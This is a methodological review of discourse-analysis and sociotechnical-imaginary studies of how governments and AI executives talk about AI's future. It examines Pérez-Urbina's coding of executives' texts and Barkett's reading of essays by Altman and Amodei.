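# Discourse and sociotechnical-imaginary studies of how people talk about AI's future: methods, findings and limits

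## What these studies examine and the ideas they use

Discourse studies of AI's future examine how governments, companies and writers describe what artificial intelligence will become. Discourse means language in use, studied as a social practice that shapes what people can say, know and do. The researchers come mostly from communication research, linguistics, and science and technology studies, the field concerned with how technology and society shape each other. Since about 2020 they have studied national AI strategies, company statements, chief executives' essays and writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They ask how such texts present a future as inevitable, desirable or dangerous, and who gains authority when readers accept that portrayal. Whether a study bears on how dangerous AI actually is depends a good deal on the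 kind of claim it makes.

The US government's web page for its 2025 *AI Action Plan* begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." It is hard to settle whether this is true, because the sentence gives no measure of dominance and no point at which the race would end.

The sentence presents the race as a present fact, without arguing for it. It makes the whole country the competitor, although private companies train most of the leading American models, and it names no rivals. Describing the situation as a race leaves going faster as the only sensible policy, whereas "negotiating over AI" or "experimenting with AI" would have left several. The lines that follow add a prize (whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards) and a promise that the nation will win.

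This analysis shows that the sentence assumes, without saying so, that other countries really are racing, that a lead in AI lasts, and that the biggest ecosystem gets to set the standards. Somebody could check these assumptions. The sentence may still be true, and there may well be a race.

### Three ways to question one sentence

Researchers put different questions to a sentence like this depending on the tradition they work in, and many studies mix traditions.

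Foucauldian discourse analysis, named after the French philosopher Michel Foucault, is the study of the rules and institutions that make some statements count as knowledge and some speakers count as experts. Foucault used doctors as one example in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969). A medical statement has force partly because a person with the right training and licence makes it in a hospital or laboratory, and the same words from a passer-by would have much less force.

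An analyst in this tradition would ask what allows a government to state "we are in a race" as something known, and who else may state it, and would care less about the sentence's grammar. Part of the answer may be that consultancies and scholars assess national AI policies for "competitiveness" and "readiness", as Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) note at the start of *Talking AI into Being*, their study of four countries' AI strategies. Once such assessments exist, officials can look up a country's place in the race as a fact, and the people who compile the assessments are treated as experts on it. Someone who thinks the whole comparison is a mistake has no ranking to cite. To show that the statement gained its standing this way, though, a researcher would need to study many texts and institutions over a long period, not just one sentence.

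Critical discourse analysis (CDA) stays much closer to the words. It is the close study of wording and argument that links texts to power relations, most often by the method of the British linguist Norman Fairclough. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a study of texts by AI executives, summarises Fairclough's three stages, which would apply to the race sentence roughly as follows:

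1. Description. The analyst looks at vocabulary, grammar and other formal features, and at the values they carry. Here that means "race", the choice of "dominance" over "leadership", and the flat present tense.
2. Interpretation. The analyst works out how the text came about and how readers could make sense of it. Officials wrote this one to introduce a policy plan. Readers have to supply the rival for themselves, and will probably draw on what they know of the space race or the arms race.
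3. Explanation. The analyst asks why the text takes this form and what it might do to the wider society, especially to relations of power. One possible explanation is that talk of a race suits a government that wants data centres built quickly.

The stages of critical discourse analysis (CDA) get steadily harder to support. Anyone with the text can check the description, but the explanation rests on things outside it. Since at least the 1990s, critics of CDA have complained about analysts' political bias, loose procedure and lack of empirical testing. Pérez-Urbina takes the complaint seriously enough to drop half of the explanation stage, and suggests possible causes for the executives' language but makes no claims about its effects. Pérez-Urbina's reason is that effects on audiences and society are very hard to establish without much more extensive empirical work.

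Analysts can misdescribe a text when they sample only one line. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He doesn't say in that sentence who is handing over the power, and a critical discourse analyst would notice at once that his own company is among those doing it. But later in the essay he does describe Anthropic's part, writing that AI already produces much of the company's code and so speeds up work on its next systems. A claim that a writer has hidden who is responsible has to rest on the whole text.

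The concept of the sociotechnical imaginary is newer and comes from research on nuclear power. It grew out of a project, funded in 2007, to compare science and technology policy in the United States, South Korea and Germany (Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*). Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim then introduced the term in *Containing the Atom* (2009), an article on the United States and South Korea. According to the article, the state in the United States presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and the key word was "containment". In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development".

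Jasanoff and Kim drew on laws as well as speeches. South Korea's 1972 constitution gained an article on encouraging science and technology for the sake of the national economy. The country's ceiling on liability for nuclear accidents was 3 billion won in 1975, about 6.2 million dollars. The government later raised it to 50 billion won, still far below the American total of 10 billion dollars. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these different visions shaped the two countries' very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

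The original definition came from this comparison, and Richter (2026) quotes it in full in *Negotiating the future of AI*. Sociotechnical imaginaries are "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show in how a particular nation designs and carries out its scientific or technological projects. They both describe futures that a state could reach and prescribe futures that it believes it ought to reach.

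In 2015, Jasanoff broadened the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries beyond the nation. She redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". In this definition, the visions rest on shared ideas of a social order that science and technology could bring about and that would in turn support science and technology. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, counts the extension to corporations, social movements and professional societies as one of two important advances in that revision. The 2015 definition is therefore the one to use for studies of companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of essays by two AI chief executives, quotes this definition but mistakenly credits it to the 2009 article.

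A researcher of imaginaries would look at the society that the race sentence promises, which the Action Plan goes on to call a "Golden Age" of innovation and human flourishing. Richter explains that frames and narratives are mainly ways of communicating, whereas an imaginary also involves powerful actors who put resources into making the future happen. The Action Plan's web page lists executive orders of 23 July 2025 on exporting American AI technology and on speeding up federal permits for data centres. Those orders, more than the word "race", make this vision a candidate for an imaginary. The researcher would still have to show that people outside the administration share it.

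The same test applies to companies, but a company is often the only source on its own actions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while asking for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this set it back against competitors. Constantin also points out that Altman and Brockman name nobody who would check that laboratories follow the rules. Researchers of imaginaries look for actions that involve sacrifice, as a pause does, but the evidence for this one comes from the same post as the vision, so it needs independent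 confirmation.

There are weaknesses in the concept itself. Richter calls it underdeveloped and finds that researchers turn it into something observable in quite different ways, so two studies that each report "an imaginary of AI" may not have found the same sort of thing. Richter's remedy is to record a fixed set of features each time:

- who puts the vision forward, and which aspect of AI it concerns
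- why the future in it is supposed to be desirable
- how far it reaches in time and space
- how certain it is supposed to be
- whom it would affect

Another difficulty is that official documents give more weight to what elites imagine, according to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Methodological Pointers*, which recommends studying them alongside images, interviews, observation and public controversies. Most AI studies in this field use only documents.

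The word "desirable" in the 2015 definition is also a problem, because the definition doesn't obviously cover human extinction, a future that almost nobody wants. Richter extends the concept to include futures that powerful actors spend resources on preventing. That seems reasonable, but it changes the definition, and researchers who apply the concept to existential-risk writing should say so.

### Ideas the studies borrow

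Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts about a technology affect events before anyone knows whether they are right. Drawing on this literature, Bareis and Katzenbach write that expectations guide activity, lend legitimacy and "foster investment". A promise that attracts enough money and talent becomes more likely to come true. Researchers use the term performativity for this capacity of a statement about the future to help bring that future about. Bareis and Katzenbach add that a bold promise can soon turn into a felt obligation to deliver on it.

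Expectations are narrower than imaginaries. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Industry 4.0, the German programme for digitising factories. Trade associations expressed expectations when they explained to their members what they needed Industry 4.0 for, which helped firms justify particular investments. The imaginary was the larger picture of Germany's industrial future and its place among competitors, within which those investments made sense.

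A vanguard vision, Stephen Hilgartner's term, is a future that a small elite close to the technology puts forward before the wider society has taken it up. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people come to share it and start working to make it real. An essay by a chief executive such as Altman or Amodei is therefore at most a vanguard vision on the day it is published.

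Some vanguard visions never catch on in society at large. Hendriks and colleagues cite research on one such case in Sweden, where technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. A researcher who reads only the founding texts cannot tell a case like this from a vision that succeeded.

The studies follow the communication scholar Vincent Mosco in how they handle claims that may or may not be true. Bareis and Katzenbach quote his line that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". To understand a myth, a researcher has to find out why it exists, why it matters to people and what it reveals about their hopes, not just show that it is mistaken. Bareis and Katzenbach add that a successful myth simplifies by separating a technology from the people and institutions that make decisions about it,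 so that the technology appears to develop by itself.

In 2021, their own example of a myth was the "apparently always imminent" arrival of general AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary by author. Five years later, Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI, a system better than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further off. He cited as evidence models that were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and strong engineers who now hand almost all their coding to AI.

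If that forecast is right, the arrival of AGI would be a fact and still a living myth in Mosco's sense. So a researcher who calls AGI a myth in this sense is not calling it false, although many readers will take it that way. Researchers themselves may not always keep the question of truth out of their analysis.

### Four kinds of claim

A single study can draw several kinds of conclusion from the same texts, and these kinds need very different support. The following sections sort findings by the four kinds of claim in the table below. Coding, in the first row, means labelling passages with categories so that a researcher can compare or count them. A corpus is the set of texts a study analyses.

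| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | The content and wording of a text | Essays by Altman and Amodei share four rhetorical moves (Barkett) | The texts, clear rules for choosing the corpus and coding it, and a second reader |
| Explanatory | Why the text takes that form | The shared moves reflect the position of the two firms more than the personalities of their heads (Barkett) | Texts by people in other positions, drafts, interviews with the authors |
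| Effect | What the text does to readers, policy or funding | National AI strategies help to lock in the futures they describe (Bareis and Katzenbach) | Budgets and laws over time, comparison cases, experiments with readers |
| Hazard | Whether, or how much, AI is in fact dangerous | Misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its makers did not intend, is a real risk (Amodei) | Tests of AI systems, records of incidents, arguments about how such systems behave |

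The methods described above work best for claims about the text itself. A sceptic can check the essays for the four moves. Explanations of why the two essays are alike are much less secure, and Barkett concedes that imitation, coordination or shared market pressures may account for part of the likeness.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to move from a claim about a text to a claim about its effects without noticing. Barkett writes that a stabilised imaginary forecloses other futures. As a claim about the text, this can be checked, because the alternatives "simply do not appear" in the essays, even to be argued against. But Barkett also writes that an imaginary narrows what is imaginable. That is a claim about people's minds, which two essays can't support, and Barkett's account of method disclaims any finding about whether audiences are persuaded. "Forecloses", "naturalizes" and "legitimates"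 can each be meant in either sense, so readers of such studies need to check which one the evidence fits.

Analysts tend to introduce claims about AI's hazards through adjectives. Pérez-Urbina defines the belief system under study as an "excessive" trust in technology, and Bareis and Katzenbach write of an "overhyped" vision of AI. How much trust is excessive depends on what the technology can do, which close reading cannot establish. These adjectives judge AI's capabilities directly and its dangers only indirectly, but the two are hard to separate because most arguments that AI threatens humanity assume very capable systems. If AI turns out to be more capable than the analyst supposed, the coding of the texts may still be valid even though the word "overhyped" would have to be dropped.

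The people under study also mix these kinds of claim. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He is making a hazard claim when he says the belief is false, because the evidence for or against that lies in how AI systems behave and how well people can control them. He also makes an effect claim, that the belief is self-fulfilling, and testing that would mean finding out what people who hold the belief go on to do.

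## Choosing and coding the texts: a worked example

Before starting a close reading, a discourse researcher has to settle a question, decide whose texts to read, cut them down to a manageable number and list what to look for. Each of these decisions can change the findings. Pérez-Urbina reports them in enough detail that a reader can check most of them and redo some of the calculations. He searches the writing of the "AI executive elite", the people who run or fund the leading AI companies, for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine (TSD), an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems.

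### The question and the speakers

Pérez-Urbina asks whether these people reproduce or challenge the doctrine, how they respond to concerns about AI, and how their writing has changed over time. A fair selection of texts is enough to answer the first two questions, but the third requires texts that are alike in everything but date. Those are much harder to find, so a researcher who mainly wants to study change should choose the corpus for that purpose from the start.

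Researchers can choose speakers by position, which anyone can check, or by reputation, which includes influential people without a title but relies more on the researcher's judgement. Pérez-Urbina mostly chooses by position. The list, from March 2025, starts with the chief executives and chief technology officers of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also includes the heads of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the managing partners of four very large venture capital firms that have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI are included for their public profile as well as their involvement in AI, which is closer to choosing by reputation.

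Pérez-Urbina's list has 19 people: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners. It leaves out scientists and journalists because the study is about people with direct power over money and development. The list is centred on the United States, so readers can't infer from the findings how the heads of Chinese or European AI companies write.

### From 32 texts to 14

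Texts had to be book chapters, opinion articles or blog posts of at least 750 words that discussed the effects of technology or AI on society. They also had to date from 2017 or later, because that was when researchers published the design that modern language models are based on. Speeches counted only if they had also been published as a post or article. A Google search found 32 such texts. None were by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, or by Musk. Pérez-Urbina suggests that the two men exert their influence through interviews, podcasts and social media.

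A researcher with too many texts can code all of them in little detail, draw some at random, or choose by a rule. With software, researchers can also analyse far more text than anyone could read closely. In *A useful methodological synergy?*, Baker, Gabrielatos and colleagues analysed 140 million words of British news articles about refugees, asylum seekers and migrants. They used software to find which words tend to occur near each other and to list each occurrence of a word with the surrounding text. One person can read all of a 14-text corpus, but a single unusual text then has a large influence on the averages.

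Pérez-Urbina chose by a rule, and ranked authors by an engagement score:

E = (w′ + d′) / 2

Here w′ comes from the logarithm of the total number of words an author wrote, and d′ from the number of different dates on which the author published. Pérez-Urbina rescales both so that the lowest author gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The logarithm keeps a few very long texts from dominating the scores. Pérez-Urbina keeps only authors who score above 0.5. Oddly, this would exclude an author who wrote the most words but published on the fewest dates, because that author would score exactly 0.5.

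Seven authors passed. Four run AI companies or divisions: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, are investors. Investors make up about a quarter of the original list but three of the seven remaining authors, and nobody from Amazon, NVIDIA or Meta is left. An average over this corpus therefore describes executives who write essays, and gives investors more weight than they had in the original list.

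Pérez-Urbina then took two texts from each author, giving priority first to different types of text, then to texts about AI over texts about technology in general, then to longer texts. Choosing different types is a sensible way to see an author's range, but it makes change hard to measure because any difference between the two texts may come from their type.

### The codes

Some researchers build their codes while reading, by grouping what they find. These codes fit the texts well but may not fit others. Other researchers start from theory, which gives them a list of codes that someone else can apply to new texts, but they risk finding only what the theory predicts. Pérez-Urbina starts from theory, using twelve codes to break down four attitudes described by critics of technology such as Evgeny Morozov, who wrote about "solutionism", the habit of treating social issues as problems with a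 single fix. Each code has an "anti" version for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes cover responses to concerns about AI.

| What the coder finds in a sentence | Codes | Counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central belief: a utopian future, technology as the driver of progress, its near-magical power, technology as always the answer, a single definition of the problem, disregard for non-technical means | CT-UF, TC-PD, CT-MP, TC-AA, SL-SP, CT-DE | for the doctrine | 2 |
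| A more specific belief, such as putting efficiency first or seeing a social issue as a technical one | SL-SF, SL-UI, TC-OS, TG-PE, TG-SO, TG-TF | for | 1 |
| A technical solution to a concern; dismissing or minimising it | ADD-ST, MAR-DI, MAR-MI | for | 2 |
| Mentioning other people's criticism; justifying, refuting, deflecting or reframing a concern | ACK-CR, ADD-JU, ADD-RE, MAR-DE, MAR-RF | for | 1 |
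| A contradiction of one of the twelve beliefs | "anti" versions | against | 2 or 1, as for the belief |
| A non-technical solution to a concern | ADD-SN | against | 2 |
| Acknowledging a risk | ACK-RI | against | 1 |

Several definitions require the coder to make a judgement. "Always the Answer" covers an "excessive conviction" that technology is the best solution, and "Unquestioning Implementation" covers a drive to roll solutions out without enough critical examination. Two coders could agree on what a sentence means and still disagree about whether its conviction is excessive. A code like "predicts that technology will raise living standards" would be less interesting, but different coders would probably apply it in the same way.

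Eight of the ten codes for responses to concerns count in favour of the doctrine. One of the eight is refutation, so an author who shows with good evidence that a worry is mistaken scores closer to the doctrine.

A proposed technical fix counts twice as much as an acknowledgement of risk. Suppose an executive writes that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and proposes software that blocks such requests. Acknowledging the risk scores one point against the doctrine, and proposing the software scores two points in its favor. Proposing a law instead would score two points against it.

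Pérez-Urbina defends this by arguing that constantly pairing risks with technical remedies makes other remedies seem impractical. That may be so, but some faults in a computer system do need technical repairs, and the proposal gets the same score whether or not the blocking software works. Somebody who thought AI might kill everyone, and wrote mostly about technical ways of preventing it, could easily be scored as a believer in the doctrine. The score therefore can't show that an author underrates the danger, or that the danger is small.

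### Turning the labels into scores

Counting shows what is typical of a text and makes it harder for the analyst to rely on one striking quotation. With close reading, the analyst can see how a sentence works in context, for instance whether the author takes an acknowledged risk seriously or quickly moves on. Pérez-Urbina combines the two methods in what he calls a "T" design. The bar of the T is sentence-by-sentence coding of the whole corpus, and the stem is a closer study of a few patterns found in the counts.

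For the counts, Pérez-Urbina works out how often each code occurs per 1,000 words, multiplies by the weight and adds up the results. This gives every text a total for the doctrine (PRO) and a total against it (ANTI), and two measures follow:

TSDA = PRO − ANTI

TSDB = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

TSDA measures adherence to the doctrine and is negative for a text that opposes it overall. TSDB measures balance. It is 0 when all the points fall on one side and 0.5 when they are split equally.

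An invented text with a PRO of 10 and an ANTI of 5 has a TSDA of 5 and a TSDB of 5/15, or 0.33. Six of its PRO points come from TC-PD, the code for technology as the driver of progress, which occurs three times per 1,000 words and has a weight of 2. With a weight of 1, TC-PD would contribute only three points. PRO would fall to 7 and TSDA to 2, while TSDB would rise to 5/12, or 0.42. Changing this one weight would cut the text's adherence by more than half and make the same text look close to balanced.

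Pérez-Urbina concedes that the weights are subjective, but argues that core beliefs and forceful dismissals should count for more than side remarks, and that equal weights would be just as much of a choice. This is reasonable, but TC-PD is one of the two most common codes in the corpus, so its weight affects many scores. Pérez-Urbina gives scores for only one set of weights. A simple check would be to recalculate them under several sets and rely only on the rankings that hold under all of them.

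Dividing by the number of words makes long and short texts comparable, but it also makes the scores of short texts more sensitive to a single sentence. One more sentence with a weight of 2 adds 2.7 points to the score of a 750-word text and 0.27 to that of a 7,500-word chapter.

### What the scores show

The average TSDA is 13.37, which Pérez-Urbina calls moderately in favour of the doctrine. The standard deviation is 22.49, and individual texts range from about −23 to 55. Both of Andreessen's texts are almost entirely in favour. Amodei's remarks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, where he presented his company's safety policy, are at the other end of the range. The executives therefore differ in how far they favour the doctrine. This is probably the study's safest finding, because the gap is too wide for a modest change in the weights to close.

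The two most common codes by far are a utopian future and technology as the driver of progress, and they occur together in ten of the 14 texts. Pérez-Urbina reads the pair as a single argument that AI is the inevitable next step and will make everyone prosperous, so the present way of developing it is legitimate. But this count shows only that both ideas appear somewhere in the same text. They could be many pages apart in a book chapter, and two very common codes would often turn up together even if no author connected them. Counting how often the two codes share a paragraph would be a better test.

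In 13 of the 14 texts, an acknowledged risk leads to a response that counts as evidence for the doctrine. The fourteenth, Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", acknowledges no risks. This is weak evidence, because eight of the ten response codes count for the doctrine, and it is hard to see how a text could discuss a risk at length without receiving one of those eight codes. It would be more informative to know how often a technical fix follows an acknowledged risk and how often a law or a public body does.

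Pérez-Urbina also finds a milder type, "Benign Techno-Optimism", which combines high hopes for technology with real objections to the doctrine and non-technical remedies. The two examples are Suleyman's article "Containment for AI" and Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The category is useful because a single score would have hidden this combination. Pérez-Urbina asks whether such writing might be a subtler way of keeping the industry in charge of its own oversight. That is possible, but if enthusiasm counts as doctrine and self-criticism may be a way to disguise it, almost nothing an executive could write would count as evidence against the theory. Evidence would have to come from what the companies do, and Pérez-Urbina recommends comparing their words with their lobbying and investments.

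### Whether two texts can show a change

Pérez-Urbina reports marked polarisation after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a general increase in writing that favours the doctrine. The dates of the texts make both trends hard to establish.

| Author | Dates of the two texts | Position relative to ChatGPT | TSDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla | September 2017, September 2024 | one before, one after | −0.94 to 32.38 |
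| Pichai | January 2020, February 2025 | one before, one after | −6.35 to 28.83 |
| Taneja | March 2018, January 2022 | both before | no rise |
| Andreessen | June 2023, October 2023 | both after | rise |
| Suleyman | September 2023, January 2024 | both after | fall |
| Amodei | November 2023, October 2024 | both after | rise |
| Altman | July 2024, September 2024 | both after | 9.51 to 55.15 |

Only Khosla and Pichai have texts from both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Khosla's score rose by 33 points over seven years, and Pichai's rose by 35 over five. But Altman's rose by 46 points in just two months, between a newspaper article and an essay on his own website. The smaller rises for Khosla and Pichai might therefore come from the occasion for each text and have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

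For example, Pichai's 2020 text is a *Financial Times* opinion article on why AI needs regulation, while his 2025 text is a company blog post about an international summit, with "A golden age of innovation" in its title. His published scores imply that his PRO total rose from about 20 to about 37 and his ANTI total fell from about 26 to about 8. About half of his apparent move towards the doctrine therefore comes from losing points against it, which authors in this corpus earn mostly by naming risks and proposing non-technical remedies. An article calling for regulation would contain many of both in any year.

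Five of the seven authors' scores rose between their two texts. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise nearly a quarter of the time.

The corpus could show growing polarisation simply because different people entered the sample. The six texts that Pérez-Urbina lists as the most extreme, four for the doctrine and two against, all date from October 2023 or later. But Altman, Andreessen, Amodei and Suleyman wrote four of them, and the corpus has nothing by any of these men from before ChatGPT. Andreessen, for example, may have been just as one-sided in 2018.

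Pérez-Urbina acknowledges part of this problem, warning that differences between an author's texts may reflect audience and occasion more than a change in the author's views. In the abstract, however, Pérez-Urbina reports the general increase without this warning.

The study attributes the increase to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China. As evidence, Pérez-Urbina notes that four of the five texts richest in utopian claims date from after ChatGPT. So do four of the top five for claims of near-magical power, four for technical framing and all five for solutionism. But ten of the 14 texts date from after ChatGPT, so we would expect three or four of any top five to do so even if the date made no difference. For one code, the justification of concerns by appeal to overriding benefits or necessity, three of the top five do, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

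Pérez-Urbina also cites the fact that 18 of the 19 people did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, taking it as a sign that they had diverged from the dominant concern for safety at the time. But people decline to sign letters for many reasons. Amodei, for example, did not sign, and about seven months later he made the remarks that score furthest against the doctrine in the corpus.

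To measure change, a researcher would do better to use texts that the same people write every year for the same readers, such as letters to shareholders, and to include several from each period. The results would be narrower, but a difference between 2021 and 2025 would be much easier to interpret.

### How far the design answers the critics

The best-known objection to critical discourse analysis (CDA) is that analysts find what they set out to find. The linguist Henry Widdowson argued that they pick the features of a text that support a political reading and ignore the rest. Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's Children*, quotes his verdict that in one of Norman Fairclough's books "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Breeze (2011), in *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics*, reports that Michael Toolan and Stubbs also criticized early CDA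 work as unsystematic. She adds that Widdowson never showed that analysts had chosen their features at random.

Pérez-Urbina's design guards well against selective quotation. The coder has to go through each text from beginning to end with a published list of codes, and the "anti" codes let the coder record contrary evidence. Because the broad pass codes what sentences claim, it also involves less guesswork about why a writer chose a particular grammatical form. Stubbs points out that a passive sentence without an agent may hide who is responsible, but that the writer may equally have left the agent out because everyone knows who it was, or to keep the sentence short.

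Bias in the coding itself is another matter. Pérez-Urbina is the only named author and reports no second coder and no figure for agreement, so there is no way to tell whether another reader would have labelled the sentences in the same way. The usual check is to have two people code some of the texts independently and compare the results with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

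If two coders agree on 80% of sentences where chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Coding even three or four texts twice would have shown readers a good deal about how reliable the coding was, especially for codes that depend on words like "excessive".

Researchers who agree on how to code the texts can still disagree about what the results mean. In *If on a winter's night two researchers…*, Marchi and Taylor tested whether two researchers who start with the same corpus, the same question and broadly the same framework would reach the same conclusions. Few research teams could do every study twice, but a second person could at least write an independent interpretation of the finished counts.

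Pérez-Urbina openly describes the study as "anti-TSD discourse from a concerned techno-optimist". This disclosure helps readers, but as Breeze argues, a researcher who declares their politics still needs to be objective.

Stubbs also complained that analysts work from fragments without asking whether they are representative. This design is clearly better on that point, because it has a defined group, a search and a stated rule for selecting texts. Breeze defends small samples, since close reading may be the only way to study how one politician or party talks. The 14 texts can support findings about their seven authors, but they are much weaker evidence about all 19 people, because the other 12 have no texts in the corpus.

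The design includes no comparison texts. Stubbs shows why comparison matters, using the word "little". In a corpus of 200 million words, he found "little girl" nearly 20 times as often as "small girl", but "little boy" only twice as often as "small boy". A reader could not learn this about the "little" in "Little Red Riding Hood" from the story alone. Pérez-Urbina has no such baseline for the average score of 13.37. Energy executives writing about solar power or health officials writing about vaccines might score 13 too. Until somebody codes texts like these, we can't know whether AI executives have unusual faith in technology or just write the way people do about things they are building.

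Stubbs thought critical discourse analysts had no theory of how repeating a phrase changes what readers take for granted. He also insisted that inferring beliefs from language alone is circular, because the only evidence for the belief is the language it is supposed to explain. Pérez-Urbina avoids this circularity for the executives by claiming to describe their public positions, not their private beliefs.

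Pérez-Urbina is less careful about claims involving readers. The study is not meant to make claims about effects, but in discussing acknowledged risks, Pérez-Urbina writes that repeating the pattern "works to naturalize" the idea that technology should repair the harm it does. Pérez-Urbina also suggests that readers who see a risk acknowledged may unconsciously become more open to the argument that follows. Both claims are about what happens in readers' minds, but no readers took part in the study.

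## Checking one reading against another: the Altman and Amodei essays

Pérez-Urbina had no second coder, but another analyst has since read two of the same 14 texts. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) is a close reading of two essays from the autumn of 2024. Altman (2024) predicted "massive prosperity" in *The Intelligence Age*, and a few weeks later Amodei described a world in which AI has helped to cure most diseases in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The two analysts used different methods, so comparing their readings isn't a proper test of agreement. But both comment on whether the essays make the future look inevitable and on who is acting in one long sentence by Altman, and readers can check the essays' wording to decide which analyst is right.

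### What Barkett found

Barkett studies only these two essays and doesn't count anything in them. Altman's essay is short and declarative, while Amodei's is long and full of hedges. Barkett looks for what they share despite these very different styles and lists four "rhetorical operations".

| Operation | What the writer does | An example from Barkett |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Disowns the role of prophet, then prophesies | Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that lifespans will double |
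| Teleological naturalization | Makes AI look like the next stage of history, when it results from choices by particular firms | Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the "Intelligence Age" next |
| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a risk and absorbs it into an optimistic story | Altman expects big changes in labour markets but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" |
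| Implicit indispensability | Makes the firm necessary to the good future without presenting it as a business | Amodei hardly mentions Anthropic, but the future he describes depends on the kind of AI it builds |

Barkett argues that the essays are alike because the two firms are in a similar position. Both are at the frontier of a powerful technology with few established rules, the commercial stakes are enormous, and the public is wary of their motives. Barkett thinks a firm in that position needs its authority to look natural, which inclines its leader to write such an essay, whatever his personality.

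Barkett acknowledges that the study covers the essays' production and not their reception, so it can describe them as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary but can't show that the attempts succeeded. Even so, Barkett writes that Amodei's criticism of prophets makes the vision "more credible to its audience".

### Whether the future is inevitable in Amodei's essay

Barkett concludes that both essays present the development of AGI as historically and morally inevitable. Pérez-Urbina puts Amodei's essay in the milder category of "Benign Techno-Optimism", partly because such texts contradict the idea that technology inevitably drives progress, but doesn't quote the sentences this label is based on.

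Barkett's main evidence comes from the end of the essay, where Amodei argues that simple moral intuitions lead to democracy and Enlightenment values, and that this is "where humanity was already headed". But Amodei introduces the claim with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett also emphasizes the phrase "eternal 1991", Amodei's name for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand, and treats it as a prediction of permanent triumph. But Amodei writes that his strategy "could optimistically lead to" such a world and that getting there would be very difficult. Similarly, Barkett reports Amodei's figures for rapid growth in sub-Saharan Africa without mentioning that Amodei calls them "a dream scenario, not what happens by default".

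There is better evidence for Barkett's reading near the start of the essay, in a sentence that Barkett's discussion of inevitability leaves out. Amodei is explaining why he usually talks about risks, and says that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, while the risks are "not predetermined". His confidence varies a good deal with the subject:

| What might happen | How sure Amodei is |
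|---|---|
| People develop AI, and many of its benefits follow | "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" |
| Powerful AI speeds up major biological discoveries at least tenfold | "my guess" |
| Developing countries overtake today's rich ones | "hopeful, though not confident" |
| AI favours democracy and peace by its nature | "no strong reason to believe" it |
| Liberal democracy triumphs | "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" |

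Barkett's reading is therefore right about the development of AI, and Pérez-Urbina's is right about what AI will do to politics. They disagree mostly because "inevitable" can apply to several things. Pérez-Urbina's code makes this harder to see because it covers technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, and a writer can accept one of these and deny another. Barkett is wrong to extend the inevitability to democracy, which Amodei explicitly says people will have to fight for.

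Even the development of AI is a complicated case, because Amodei writes that when "(or if)" powerful AI will arrive is a separate topic, and asks readers to assume for the sake of the essay that it comes reasonably soon. Readers may well forget that this is an assumption, but only a study of readers could show that they do.

His later writing makes much the same division. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and said it was "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough to handle it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the sentence about inevitability and presented the essay as a warning. A writer can therefore call AI inevitable to alarm people as well as to reassure them, so an analyst who finds the word still has to work out why the writer used it.

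### Who acts in the "melt sand" passage

Altman offers "one narrow way to look at human history". After thousands of years of progress, he writes, "we have figured out how to melt sand", add impurities, arrange it into computer chips, run energy through it and end up with systems that can create increasingly capable AI.

Barkett sees hardly any human agency in Altman's account, in which humanity reaches AI by following a set course rather than by choosing to. Pérez-Urbina finds that Altman explicitly gives humanity agency with the phrase "we have figured out", though only in the service of technology.

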